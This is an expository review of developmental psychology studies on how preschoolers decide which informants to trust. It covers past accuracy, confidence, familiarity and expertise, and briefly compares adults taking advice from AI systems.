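# Selective trust in informants and deference to confident but mistaken teachers

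## What is selective trust and how is it tested?

Selective trust means believing some informants more than others because of what the learner knows about them or has seen them do. Developmental psychologists study it mainly in children aged three to five, who must rely on other people to learn many things, such as the names of objects, the existence of germs and the shape of the Earth. Other researchers study much the same question in adults who take advice from experts and, more recently, from AI systems. Both children and adults can err by believing an informant who is wrong or doubting one who is right.

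In a typical experiment, from Corriveau and Harris's *Choosing your informant* (2009), a child at a preschool in Buffalo, New York, looks at a photograph of a squeegee and cannot name it. The child then watches a short film in which a man puts the squeegee on a table between two women, one a teacher at the child's school and the other a teacher from elsewhere. He asks each woman what it is called. One says it is a snegg and the other says it is a hoon. The experimenter pauses the film, repeats both answers and asks the child which is right. Both words are made up, so the child can choose between them only by deciding which woman to trust.

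Each woman in the film is an informant, meaning a person, text or machine that tells a learner something. Her statement is testimony when it is taken as a reason to believe what she says. A child who answers "snegg" endorses the first woman's answer, meaning the child adopts it for whatever reason. Deference is narrower. It means adopting an answer because of who gave it, either against one's own evidence or without any. Jaswal and colleagues (2014), in *Can't stop believing*, reserve "deferential" for children who believe what they hear even when it conflicts with what they have seen. Under the wider definition, a child who says "snegg" because the teacher said so is also deferring, and it is sensible to do so.

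### Two informants who disagree

The squeegee trial is one step in a conflicting-sources task, in which two informants give different answers and the learner picks one. The task usually opens with a history phase. In the version that Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) describe in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, children watch clips of two women naming four familiar objects, such as a spoon, a bottle, a brush and a doll. One woman calls the brush a brush, and the other calls it a plate. After each clip, the experimenter repeats both answers and asks for the child's own, which confirms that the child knows the word. By the end, each woman has a track record, meaning how often she has been right as far as the child can tell. The experimenter then asks which woman was not very good at answering.

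In the test phase, the objects are unfamiliar, such as a toilet flapper or a sprinkler head. Before each clip, the child answers the "ask" question by choosing which woman to ask for the object's name. Each woman then gives a different invented name, and the child answers the "endorse" question by saying which name they think is correct. The sound of a word cannot sway the answer to the "ask" question, because the child answers it before hearing either name. Corriveau and Harris expected to pool the two measures because earlier experiments had found no systematic difference between them.

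Some features of the experimental design are meant to rule out less interesting explanations for children's choices. Pasquini and colleagues made the woman in pink accurate for half the children and the woman in yellow accurate for the other half, so that a preference for pink would not be mistaken for trust in accuracy. They also alternated which woman spoke first.

Two earlier papers developed the design. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, introduced three- and four-year-olds to an accurate and an inaccurate labeller, then invited them to learn new names from the pair. They also asked the children which informant was which. Children who could tell them apart consistently across two tasks favoured the accurate one when learning new names, while the others chose indiscriminately. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*,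 ran three experiments with 119 children. One compared an accurate speaker with an inaccurate one, another compared a knowledgeable speaker with one who admitted not knowing the names, and the last extended the method to nonverbal information.

In the accurate-versus-inaccurate experiment, four-year-olds used the women's past accuracy to decide whom to trust, but three-year-olds did not. Pasquini and colleagues suspected that the younger children struggled partly because they lost track of who was who. They kept the women in the same seats, referred to them by shirt colour and added a fourth familiar object to the original three. With those changes, three-year-olds also favoured a woman who had never been wrong. A poor score on this task can therefore reflect trouble telling two strangers apart rather than indifference to error.

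### What a score means

Suppose a child sides with the previously accurate woman on three of the four test objects. This is only weak evidence that the child trusts her more than the other informant. A child who guessed at random would side with her on two objects on average, but would often do so on more. Of the 16 equally likely patterns of guesses, four side with her exactly three times and one sides with her all four times. A guesser would therefore score three or better 5 times in 16, or about 31% of the time, and would get a perfect score one time in 16.

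Researchers therefore compare a group's average score with two, the average expected from guessing. If twenty children average three, they have sided with the accurate woman 60 times out of 80. Twenty children who were guessing would be expected to do so 40 times, and the total would seldom be more than nine away from that, so the result is hard to put down to luck.

A result can be above chance and still be modest. In an experiment from *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers with no track record to go by sided with the more confident speaker on 2.35 of four trials, or 58.8% of the time. That was reliably above the two expected by chance, but many choices still went the other way. A group average can also differ from what most individuals do. In a study described in *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, children and adults chose between answers from their teacher and answers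 from the internet. The group leaned slightly towards the teacher, but most participants alternated between the two.

### One informant and nobody to contradict her

Outside the laboratory, children rarely hear two people give different names for the same object in quick succession. More often, one person tells them something and they have to decide whether to believe it. Single-informant tasks reproduce that situation, and the most stringent ones give the child evidence that the informant is wrong.

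Ma and Ganea (2010), in *Dealing with conflicting information*, had children watch an adult hide a toy in one place and then say it was in another. Four- and five-year-olds looked where they had seen the toy go, but most three-year-olds looked where the adult had said. Children that young seem especially inclined to trust speech. Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, misled three-year-olds about the location of a sticker, using either a false statement or an arrow placed on the wrong spot. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to search in the opposite place, while those who heard the false statement kept being fooled.

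In other single-informant tasks, the child can judge a new claim only by remembering the speaker's past mistakes. Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu (2014), in *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants*, tested 182 three- and four-year-olds this way. When a previously inaccurate informant spoke alone, children systematically accepted her labels. When a newcomer with no record also offered information, they preferred the newcomer. When the newcomer was available but offered nothing, they accepted the inaccurate informant's word instead of asking the newcomer.

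So the same child can look discerning in one task and gullible in the other, partly because a small difference in trust can produce a perfect score when the child has to choose. Suppose a child would believe the first woman 19 times in 20 and the second 18 times in 20 when hearing each alone. Made to choose between them, that child might consistently prefer the first and score four out of four, despite being willing to believe almost anything the second woman said.

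Luchkina, Corriveau and Sobel (2020), in *I don't believe what you said before*, also point out that two conflicting labels may lead a child to suspect that at least one speaker is unreliable, and so to watch both more closely. A child who hears only one speaker doesn't get this cue. Rejecting what a lone speaker says may also take effort. Jaswal and colleagues found that deferential children had more difficulty suppressing a dominant response than sceptical children did, and they suggest that disbelief requires holding back a habit of belief that normally serves children well. On that account, some children who follow a false statement might have doubted it if they had been able to hold back that habit.

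*Selective Trust in Preschoolers*, a systematic review of 45 studies published between 2008 and 2018, counted 28 that contrasted two informants and 11 that used a single speaker. Its conclusion that children are not naïve consumers of information therefore rests mostly on studies that offered them a rival answer to choose.

### Judging the source and checking the claim

A learner can try to avoid error by judging the source or by checking the claim. Judging the source means working out how far the informant deserves to be believed, while checking the claim means testing it against evidence that does not depend on the informant's word.

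In the history phase of the conflicting-sources task, the child can check what each informant says, because the child already knows that a brush is not a plate. In the test phase, the child can't check. One woman calls a squeegee a snegg and the other calls it a hoon, but nothing about the object favours either name, and both are in fact wrong. Researchers therefore score whether the child agrees with the informant who was right earlier, not whether the answer is true. A high score is evidence that a child can apply a judgement about a person to a new claim, but it is little evidence of whether the child would test a claim that could be tested.

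Learners can also judge a source by more than its track record. An informant may be competent but dishonest, and Sperber and colleagues (2010) regard dishonesty as the larger problem for anyone who relies on communication. A learner may consider how confident the informant sounds, which helps only if the informant is well calibrated, meaning that their expressed confidence matches how often they are right. A learner may also consider what the informant could have known. In experiments that *Gaining knowledge via other minds* reviews, children believed an informant about the softness of a hidden toy when she had felt it and disregarded her when she had only seen it. They could do this without touching the toy themselves, so they were still judging her as a source.

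Researchers disagree about how much thought goes into these judgements. Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill (2010), in *Children's Selective Learning from Others*, compare a lean reading of the naming task with a rich one. On the lean reading, children ignore an inaccurate speaker without wondering why she is wrong, as adults ignore a clock that keeps bad time. On the rich reading, they see errors as fallible evidence of a lasting trait. An experiment in which one speaker misnamed objects while blindfolded gives the clock comparison some support. Children understood that the blindfold had caused her mistakes, yet did not excuse them once it was off. In a game about hidden toys, however, children did excuse a speaker who had made mistakes because she lacked information. Nurmsoo and colleagues leave this discrepancy unresolved.

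An even leaner possibility is that children pay more attention to the accurate speaker and so learn her words better. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) tested this in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* by reversing the phases. Five-year-olds heard two speakers apply the same new word to different objects and only afterwards found out which speaker named familiar things correctly. Of these children, 69% chose the accurate speaker's object, and more than half of those who did gave her reliability as their reason. Attention during the history phase cannot explain this result, because that phase came after the children had heard the new word.

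A single endorsement does not show whether a learner judged the source or checked the claim. In the hidden-toy task, when the adult tells the truth, a child who searches in the right place may be following the adult or relying on what he or she saw. When the adult's statement is false, a child who disregards it may distrust the adult or may simply be confident in what he or she saw. Ma and Ganea found that three-year-olds disregarded the false statement either after searching successfully based on what they had seen or after a single experience of an adult being unreliable. The first experience plausibly strengthened their faith in their own evidence and the second weakened their faith in the speaker, yet both groups searched in the same place.

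Telling the two apart takes an experiment that keeps one constant and varies the other. Nurmsoo and colleagues describe a study in which 18-month-olds stood at the top of a walkway while their mothers, at the bottom, encouraged them to come down or warned them not to. The infants ignored encouragement when the slope was clearly too steep and warnings when it was clearly easy, but followed their mothers' advice when they could not tell. The source was the same throughout, so the slope must have made the difference. Luchkina and colleagues instead kept the lesson the same and varied the teacher's accuracy. A woman on video taught children two new words and then named familiar objects either correctly or incorrectly. On later questions about new words, children who had seen her name the familiar objects correctly answered 78% of trials correctly, against 55% for those who had seen her name them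 incorrectly. The gap disappeared when a different woman made the mistakes, which suggests that it depended on how the children viewed the teacher.

Studies of adults often use a judge–adviser task, in which a person answers a question, receives advice and then gives a final answer. The first answer shows what the person thought before the advice. These studies often measure over-reliance, which is accepting the adviser's answer when it is wrong, and discrimination, which is how much more often a person accepts the adviser's true claims than the false ones.

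Final accuracy is a poor substitute for either. Suppose an adviser is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A person who accepts everything gets 90 right with no discrimination. A person who accepts 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones has a discrimination of 30 percentage points but gets only 85 right, 81 by accepting true claims and 4 by rejecting false ones. Because blind trust in a good adviser can produce more correct answers than imperfect scrutiny, a high score doesn't prove that the person checked the claims. Good discrimination doesn't prove it either, since the person may have noticed only that the adviser sounded less sure when wrong.

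### When the learner needs the helper

Scaffolding is help that lets a learner do a task they could not do alone, as when an adult talks a child through a jigsaw puzzle. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for what a learner can do with a more competent partner but not yet alone. A scaffolded judge is a person or model that decides a question with help from a more capable system, such as a reader who decides whether a proof is sound while an AI system explains the steps. The helper's errors matter more than an ordinary adviser's because the judge gets some of the understanding needed to catch a mistake from the helper. A faulty explanation can therefore mislead the judge about both the answer and whether it has passed a test.

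## Do children keep track of who has been right?

Children mostly keep track of who has been right. In three meta-analyses, which together pooled 51 studies and 88 experiments, children aged three to six favoured the more knowledgeable of two informants by a medium to large margin, and four-year-olds did so more often than three-year-olds.

*Children's Selective Trust* (Tong, Wang and Li, 2019) reports how strongly an informant's past accuracy affects children's trust at different ages. It uses an effect size called d, which expresses a difference as a multiple of the spread in children's scores. At age three, the median d was 0.60 when children chose whom to ask and 0.61 when they chose whose answer to endorse. At age four, the medians were 0.80 and 0.96. For comparison, three-year-olds in the easiest condition that Pasquini and colleagues tested endorsed the accurate woman's answer on 67%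 of trials, which is a d of about 0.6.

Medians of published results will be too high if researchers tend to leave null results unpublished. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance, gives some protection against this. Schütte and colleagues preregistered their study of five-year-olds, which included a task in the usual order after the reversed one. In the usual order, 30 of the 39 children who made a choice sided with the previously accurate speaker. This supports the basic preference for accurate speakers, although its typical size could still be smaller than the medians.

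Children also favour informants with positive social characteristics, and this preference can conflict with their preference for accuracy. In the meta-analyses, three-year-olds showed no consistent preference for a more knowledgeable informant whose social characteristics were negative, whereas four- to six-year-olds preferred the more knowledgeable informant. Tong and colleagues found weaker effects when the two preferences conflicted, with medians of −0.03 for asking and −0.17 for endorsing. So a competing social trait can cancel the usual preference for accuracy, at least in some experiments.

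### Counting errors

Few people are always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues varied how often each woman named familiar objects correctly. They ran two experiments with 98 children in all. The table shows how often the children then endorsed the more accurate woman's name for an unfamiliar object, where guessing would give 50%.

| Accuracy of the two women | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
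|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (first experiment) | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% (second experiment) | 51% | 62% |

Four-year-olds did better than chance in every condition, but three-year-olds did so only when one woman had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds start by trusting everyone and then stop trusting anyone who makes a single error. Such a child would see a woman who is right three times out of four as no better than one who is always wrong. Consistent with this, when the experimenter asked which woman was not very good at answering, some children, mostly three-year-olds, objected that neither was good. But this account doesn't explain why three-year-olds in the last condition correctly answered 68% of the questions about how good each woman had been,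 yet did not use that knowledge when choosing between the women's answers.

Four-year-olds could have passed the first experiment with two simple rules, trusting anyone who was always right and distrusting anyone who was always wrong. Neither rule helps when one woman is right three times out of four and the other only once, so the 62% in that condition suggests that four-year-olds track how often each person errs. But the evidence is slim, because when the same children chose whom to ask, they picked the more accurate woman only 53% of the time, no better than guessing.

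It was also unclear whether four-year-olds only count errors or weigh them against correct answers. *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant's ongoing accuracy* (Ronfard and Lane, 2016) used a single informant to distinguish these possibilities. In the study's videos, a woman named Tracy looked into two cups and said which one held a sticker. The child chose a cup and then saw inside both. Tracy was right in three of the four rounds, and her one error came in the first, second or third. The 120 children were aged four to seven, and the experimenter told them they could choose either cup, to reduce pressure to agree with Tracy.

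The middle column below follows from the odds ratios that Ronfard and Lane report. The last column is an illustration, explained underneath.

| Tracy's record so far | Children who followed her | Simple tally |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 68% | 67% |
| Wrong once | 26% | 25% |
| Right once | 79% | 88% |
| Right once, wrong once | 49% | 54% |
| Right twice | 90% | 92% |
| Right twice, wrong once | 74% | 67% |

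Children's trust in Tracy differed among the three records containing one error, so they were not only counting errors. Nor were they only considering the proportion of errors, because they trusted her more after two correct claims than when she had no record. Ronfard and Lane think children most likely use all the right and wrong answers they have seen.

Children might need no more than the simple tally to do this. In the tally, a child first treats Tracy as though she had already been right 0.4 times and wrong 0.2 times. The child then adds each new result to those starting values and trusts her according to her share of right answers. In all six cases, the tally comes within nine percentage points of what the children did. This doesn't show that children reason this way, since the starting values were fitted to the data. But such small values do reflect how quickly one or two results changed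 the children's minds.

Children's trust in Tracy depended on more than whether she had been right in the previous round. Immediately after her error, 26% followed her if the error was her first claim, 51% if she had been right once before and 86% if she had been right twice. Trust also recovered. By the fourth round, every child had seen her be right twice and wrong once, and Ronfard and Lane found no robust effect of when the error had occurred.

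Younger children may respond less to a single informant's record of accuracy. Li and Yow (2018) mention earlier work in which that record made little difference. Ronfard and Lane's participants were older, averaging more than five and a half years, and saw after every round whether Tracy had been right.

### Familiar teachers, adults and machines

Most of the people who teach a young child are people the child knows. Corriveau and Harris used their squeegee task to test whether a few errors could undo children's trust in a familiar teacher. At first, the children preferred their own teacher to an unfamiliar one, choosing her on 68% of trials at age three, 64% at four and 78% at five. Half of the children then watched their own teacher misname four familiar objects while the other teacher named them correctly, and the other half saw the reverse.

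Three-year-olds who had seen their own teacher get everything wrong still endorsed her new words 57% of the time, compared with 61% for those who had seen her get everything right. Among four-year-olds the figures were 52% and 93%, and among five-year-olds they were 15% and 88%. Each group had only about ten children, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the youngest and oldest children is too large to be explained by the small groups.

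Memory may explain some of the younger children's loyalty. Right after seeing their own teacher's errors, three-year-olds correctly answered 67% of the questions about how good the two teachers had been. After four more trials with new objects, they answered 27% correctly. Four-year-olds fell from 75% to 54%, while five-year-olds barely changed. Corriveau and Harris suggest that the younger children misremembered information that did not fit their existing view of the teacher.

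Children's preference for the more accurate informant can last longer when both informants are strangers. In *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that three- and four-year-olds still had this preference a week later. Pasquini and colleagues, who describe the experiment, add that the preference weakened slightly over the week, but they take its persistence as a sign that the children had not dismissed the original errors as a joke.

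Children often start out trusting adults more than other children, but seeing who is right can change that. In an experiment by Jaswal and Neely that Pasquini and colleagues summarise, preschoolers at first preferred an adult informant to a child. After seeing the child name things correctly and the adult name them wrongly, they preferred the child.

Past accuracy may matter less to young children when the informant is human. *Living in a digital ecology* compared three- and four-year-olds' trust in accurate and inaccurate voice assistants, robots and people. The children trusted or distrusted the machines according to their past accuracy, but generally trusted the humans, even those who had been wrong. This exception to the usual result suggests that young children can notice a person's errors without always trusting that person less.

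### Good at what, and wrong for what reason?

A count of someone's right and wrong answers doesn't show whether they know one subject well and another badly, or whether they made a mistake for reasons that no longer apply.

Children take some account of expertise. *The Development of Selective Trust*, by Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy, reviews experiments in which children from age three met one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at fixing them. The children went to the first to learn a toy's name and to the second to get a toy repaired. Children of this age also took questions about food to adults and questions about toys to other children.

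Yet children can also generalise in ways that make little sense to an adult. Hermes and colleagues describe a study in which children expected a strong person to be better than a weak one at naming unfamiliar objects, and an accurate speaker to be better than an inaccurate one at lifting a heavy dumbbell. When the same children compared a strong person with a knowledgeable one, they expected the strong person to be better at lifting and the knowledgeable one to be better at naming. They could tell the two abilities apart, but did so only when neither person seemed better overall.

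*Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed* (Nurmsoo and Robinson, 2009) tested whether children excuse errors made without access to the facts. Children aged three to six played a game with a monkey puppet in which players had to work out which of two toys was inside a tunnel. The toys in each pair differed only in colour or only in hardness. Anyone who looked through the tunnel's window could identify a toy by its colour, but someone who reached in and felt it could only guess the colour.

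In one experiment, children saw a puppet make three mistakes in a row about toys. For 35 children, the mistakes were excusable because the puppet had only touched toys that differed in colour or only looked at toys that differed in hardness. For the other 32, the puppet was wrong despite having all the information it needed. Each child then had to guess from the wrong kind of evidence, and the puppet, which now had the right kind, contradicted the guess. Of the children who had seen excusable mistakes, 25 of 35 believed the puppet on both test trials, compared with 11 of 32 in the other group. As a group, those 32 children answered much as if they were ignoring the puppet and guessing.

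Children in the blindfold experiment made no such allowance. Nurmsoo and Robinson suggest that children may be stricter about words because a wrong word will mislead them repeatedly, whereas a mistake about one hidden toy matters only once. Another possibility is that the usual naming task lacks the social cues that prompt children to think about what a speaker knows.

An apology seems to do less to restore trust than a good excuse. Half of Ronfard and Lane's participants heard Tracy say she was sorry and had made a mistake. These children were more likely to think her error was accidental, but they did not trust her next claim any more than the others did. Unlike the puppet's lack of information, her apology gave them no reason to expect that she would do better next time. Ronfard and Lane suggest testing an apology that includes an explanation, such as that she could not see the sticker.

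### Inferring knowledge or following an impression

These findings are mixed on whether children infer what an informant knows (the rich reading) or just follow a generally good or bad impression of the informant (the lean reading). The results with the toy fixer and the excused puppet favour the rich reading, while the result with the strong person credited with a good vocabulary favours the lean one.

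Hermes and colleagues propose that children do both. In their dual-process account, fast, automatic processes supply a default answer, which slower, more effortful reasoning can override. One default is to trust whatever people say. Another, which applies when informants differ, is to "trust the better" one without asking what that person is better at. A child choosing between a strong person and a weak one stops at this default, but when one person is strong and the other knowledgeable, neither is obviously better, so the child has to think about which ability the task requires.

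Differences between children fit this account fairly well. Older children were better at matching the strong and the knowledgeable person to suitable tasks, as were children with stronger executive function, which includes the ability to hold back a habitual response. Children who could not say which person was smart and which was strong chose at random. Executive function made no such difference in the easier comparison, where one person was simply better than the other. Even children who reasoned well in the harder comparison relied on the crude preference in the easier one, which is difficult to explain if reasoning just replaces impressions as children grow up.

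The blindfold experiment is harder for the dual-process account to explain. In one version, both speakers misnamed everything, but only one had been wearing a blindfold. Neither had the better record, so on this account children should have stopped to think and favoured the speaker with an excuse. They showed no preference. Perhaps they lacked the mental resources to use what they understood about the blindfold, but an account that can always appeal to missing resources is hard to refute. Adding more defaults makes it even harder. *Children's Selective Trust in the Perspectives of Dual-Process Model*, for example, proposes an "associative heuristic" by which children link an informant's surface features with past behaviour. A stronger test would be to check the prediction by Hermes and colleagues that rushed or distracted adults should show the same crude preferences as young children.

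Schütte and colleagues also checked more directly whether attention could explain the children's choices in their reversed task. They measured where the children looked while the two speakers named familiar objects, and those who later chose the accurate speaker's object had looked at each speaker for about 28 seconds. The preference also held when the experimenter showed the objects on paper without the speakers. Of the 40 children who made a choice, 31 picked the accurate speaker's object.

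The children's reasons are more revealing. Of the 17 who mentioned the speakers' reliability, 16 had chosen the accurate speaker's object, compared with 13 of the other 25, which is about what guessing would produce. Forty of the 42 children could say who was better at naming things, so knowing this was not enough to make them use it. Some five-year-olds therefore reason explicitly about reliability. The result does not rule out the "trust the better" default, since a child who had decided that one speaker was simply the good one could also have gone back and preferred her object.

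Other evidence weakens the case that children's trust in a person depends on their view of her mind. Eighteen of the children Pasquini and colleagues tested failed every question in a standard test of understanding that people can hold false beliefs. These children still favoured the more accurate woman more often than chance overall. In Ronfard and Lane's game, children rated Tracy as less nice and less smart after her error, but those ratings did not explain how much they trusted her next claim.

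In *Children's and adults' epistemic trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, Ronfard and Lane later had Tracy be wrong six times in a row. Both children and adults lost trust in her. The adults came to see her as smarter and less nice, and almost all thought she was misleading them on purpose. Children's opinions of her became only slightly more negative. So children and adults can show similar distrust of someone while having different ideas about why she is wrong.

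*Savvy or Haphazard* gave 176 children aged three to six separate tasks in which the clue to an informant's knowledge was past accuracy, confidence or opportunity to see the relevant facts. If selective trust depended on one general ability to infer knowledge, children who used one clue well should tend to use the others well, but their performance was mostly uncorrelated across the tasks. The result doesn't support a single ability, though tasks of this kind are often short and their scores noisy, which could hide a modest correlation.

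### Trust before there is a record

Children can track an informant's accuracy only if they already know some of the answers. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, proposed that when the subject is unfamiliar, children judge a new informant by how much that person tells them.

In one study, children aged about four to eleven asked two animal puppets about made-up words. One puppet gave answers that were certain to be true but uninformative, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur". The other gave answers that might have been false, such as "a dibleur is a bird". Children preferred to ask the second puppet and to endorse its answers, and they still favored it when both puppets named unfamiliar objects. This preference appeared on some measures by age four and on all of them by five. When the experimenter asked which puppet was best at explaining things,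 98 of 114 children chose the informative one.

The preference did not hold when the puppets talked about familiar things and one of them was plainly wrong. Another 110 children heard one puppet say "a shoe is a shoe" and the other say something like "a bird is a shoe". When these children later had to learn new names, they trusted the puppet that had stated the obvious. This result, from a preregistered study, also adds to the evidence that children avoid informants who have been clearly wrong.

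A second study, with 159 children, tested judgements of knowledge more directly. Children heard two characters describe the same unfamiliar thing and said which one knew more about it. They tended to choose the character who gave more information. They also favoured "birds with a very long yellow beak" over "birds with eyes and a beak", which adds words but little information. Length alone therefore does not explain their choices, which fit the rich reading better than a simple liking for people who talk more.

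Bernard and colleagues argue that the inference is reasonable, since people who know a subject find it easier to give detailed answers. But a more detailed answer can also be wrong in more ways. If dibleurs turn out to have black beaks, a speaker who said they have yellow beaks is wrong, even if they are birds. The children could not find out what a dibleur was, so they could have trusted a speaker who made up the beak as much as one who knew.

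## Does a confident manner outweigh a record of errors?

Before children know a speaker's record, they can also use how sure the speaker sounds as a clue. They tend to favour people who seem confident, although the preference is often weak. When a confident speaker has always been wrong and a hesitant one has always been right, four-year-olds show no clear preference, while children over five mostly side with the hesitant speaker.

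### Words, tone and gesture

People show how confident they are through their words ("I know" rather than "I guess"), tone of voice, and gestures and expressions such as a nod or a shrug. Toddlers respond to gestures and expressions before they can tell much from the words. Birch, Akmal and Frampton (2010, cited in Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) found that two-year-olds were more likely to copy someone who looked confident than someone who looked unsure. Brosseau-Liard and Poulin-Dubois (2014), in *Sensitivity to Confidence Cues Increases during the Second Year of Life*, studied 70 children aged 18 or 24 months and found that this sensitivity was still developing between those ages.

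By age four, children can also judge confidence from words alone. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, described in *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?* (Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024), two puppets disagreed about which box held a piece of candy. Four- and five-year-olds tended to believe the puppet that said it "knew" over the one that said it "thought". Younger children have shown a similar preference when they could see and hear several signs of confidence at once. Jaswal and Malone's *Turning Believers into Skeptics* (2007), for example, found that three-year-olds were sensitive to signs of a speaker's credibility, including how certain the speaker seemed.

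However, the effect is fragile at this age. Juteau and colleagues asked 67 children aged about two and a half to just over three to choose between two made-up names, one offered confidently and the other hesitantly. On the first trial, 69% chose the confident woman's name, but on the next four only about half did. The experimenters had the impression that many children were just repeating the last name they heard. In a second task, children of the same age watched a man play with unfamiliar toys. On average they copied 2.16 of his four actions when he looked confident and 1.80 when he looked unsure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This task always came after the naming one, so the children may have been tired.

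Most experiments combine words, tone and gesture to make the contrast between speakers obvious, so they reveal little about which of these signs children rely on.

### When the confident speaker has been wrong

In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) tested what happens when confidence and accuracy conflict. They showed 96 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women talking about animals. Half of the children first heard them describe a whale, a duck, a cow and a frog. One woman was wrong every time but sounded certain, saying "Oh, I know!" and raising a finger before announcing, for example, that whales live in the ground. The other was right every time but said "I guess", shrugged and looked puzzled.

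In the test phase, the women disagreed about the names of four unfamiliar animals. For example, one called a fish a lanternfish and the other called it a paddlefish. Each woman kept the confident or hesitant manner she had shown earlier. The other half of the children saw only this phase, so they knew nothing about either woman's accuracy.

Children who had seen the confident woman make mistakes sided with her on 40.5% of trials, compared with 58.8% for children who had no information about past accuracy. Both differences from chance are barely statistically significant. If the children had been guessing, results at least this far from 50% would occur about 5% of the time for the first group and 3% for the second.

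Among the children who had seen the history, the younger half, aged up to five years and one month, sided with the confident woman 49% of the time, compared with 32% for the older half. Age made no difference when children had only confidence to go by, so the older children still cared about confidence but gave it less weight when they had seen the history.

Forgetting does not seem to explain the younger children's results. After the test, 35 of the 48 children who had seen the history correctly said which woman had been right. Eight younger and five older children got this wrong, and leaving them out made the link with age slightly stronger.

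Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch offer two explanations. Younger children may understand that both confidence and past accuracy are signs of knowledge without realising that accuracy is the better one. Or they may already see accuracy as the better sign but have trouble ignoring a confident manner. On the second account, children's ability to act on their judgement of the two women changes more with age than the judgement itself. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because younger children would choose at about chance under either.

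It also cannot show how much the women's manner reduced the effect of their records, since no group saw an accurate and an inaccurate woman who sounded equally sure. As a rough comparison, four-year-olds tested by Pasquini and colleagues endorsed an always-accurate woman over an always-inaccurate one 88% of the time. In this experiment, a group that was older on average sided with the accurate woman only 59.5% of the time. The two experiments used different materials, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to confidence. Still, a confident manner may protect a speaker from some, but not all, of the distrust that her errors would otherwise cause.

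The records in this experiment also differed as much as possible. A confident speaker who was only occasionally wrong might keep much more of a young child's trust.

### How much does confidence alone sway children?

The preference for a confident speaker is easiest to measure when children know nothing about either speaker's accuracy. Juteau, Cossette and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Differences in Children's Preference to Learn From a Confident Informant*, measured it under this condition, using pairs of women who disagreed about animals or foods. The table lists their results with those of the other experiments in which children had to choose between a confident and a hesitant speaker. Guessing would give 50%.

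| Experiment | Age | Sided with the confident speaker |
|---|---|---|
| *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, no history | 4–5 | 59% |
| Juteau and colleagues (2019), same task on two visits | 4–5 | 59%, then 63% |
| Juteau and colleagues (2019), two versions in one session | 3–5 | 65% and 58% |
| Juteau and colleagues (2024), made-up names | 4–5 | 73% |
| Juteau and colleagues (2024), made-up names | 2–3 | 55% |

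A group that sides with the confident speaker 59% of the time is behaving as if confidence determined about 18% of its choices and the rest were made by coin toss. At 73%, confidence would determine 46%. It isn't clear why the effect was so much larger in that experiment. Perhaps made-up names give children little else to go on, whereas a claim about a real animal may sound more or less plausible whoever makes it. In the 2014 experiment, children preferred one of the two sets of answers, and this preference affected their choices more than whether they had seen the confident woman make mistakes.

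These figures don't justify strong claims about how easily a confident manner sways children. *New research*, a news item from the University of British Columbia's psychology department, says that "both adults and children confuse poise for expertise" and that children become more discerning by about age eight. Some children do follow confident speakers who turn out to be wrong, but siding with the more confident of two strangers is reasonable when there is nothing else to go on, because people who know the answer usually sound surer than people who don't. A speaker who says "I guess" is also telling the listener that she is unsure, so a child who discounts her answer may be listening to her words rather than being swayed by the other speaker's poise.

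The averages are also a poor guide to any particular child. Juteau and colleagues (2019) gave 48 children the same four-trial task twice, usually about a week apart. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.41 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Another 50 children did two similar versions of the task in a single session, and the correlation was only 0.24. Even the higher figure may overstate the task's reliability, since children could have remembered their earlier answers or found the same answers appealing both times.

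There may be few lasting differences between children in how readily they side with the confident speaker. If every child had the same 60% chance of doing so on each trial, luck alone would give scores out of four a standard deviation of about 0.98. The standard deviations in the two studies ranged from 0.97 to 1.12, so most of the variation could be luck. Juteau and colleagues consider this possibility along with two others: that a child's preference changes from one occasion to the next, and that the task measures a stable preference badly. Under any of these explanations, we can't conclude that a child who sides with the confident speaker on all four trials is unusually gullible.

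### A confident person or a confident moment?

A child who hears someone speak confidently could conclude that the speaker knows this particular answer, or that the speaker is knowledgeable in general. A child who draws the second conclusion might still believe the speaker when the speaker no longer sounds confident.

Juteau and colleagues (2024) tested this by having speakers change their manner. In their first experiment, 51 four- and five-year-olds watched two women name pictures of familiar objects, one confidently and the other hesitantly. The children could not see the pictures, so they could not tell who was right. The women then gave conflicting made-up names for five unfamiliar objects. For some children, each woman kept her earlier manner, while for others the women swapped manners.

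Children sided with the woman who sounded confident at the time almost as often when the two women had swapped manners (71% of trials) as when they had not (75%). Even on the first trial after the swap, 81% chose the woman who had just started to sound confident.

Another experiment, with 41 children of the same age, removed all signs of confidence from the test phase. The experimenter read out names that the women had supposedly written down, and the children sided with the previously confident woman only half the time. The 28 children who remembered which woman had been confident and which hesitant sided with her 56% of the time, which could still be chance. The children also weren't reliably more likely to say that the previously confident woman knew a lot about bugs or planets. Juteau and colleagues conclude that children this age treat confidence mainly as a sign of what a speaker knows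 at that moment, though they can't rule out a small lasting effect. They think this should reassure parents and teachers who admit they are unsure of an answer.

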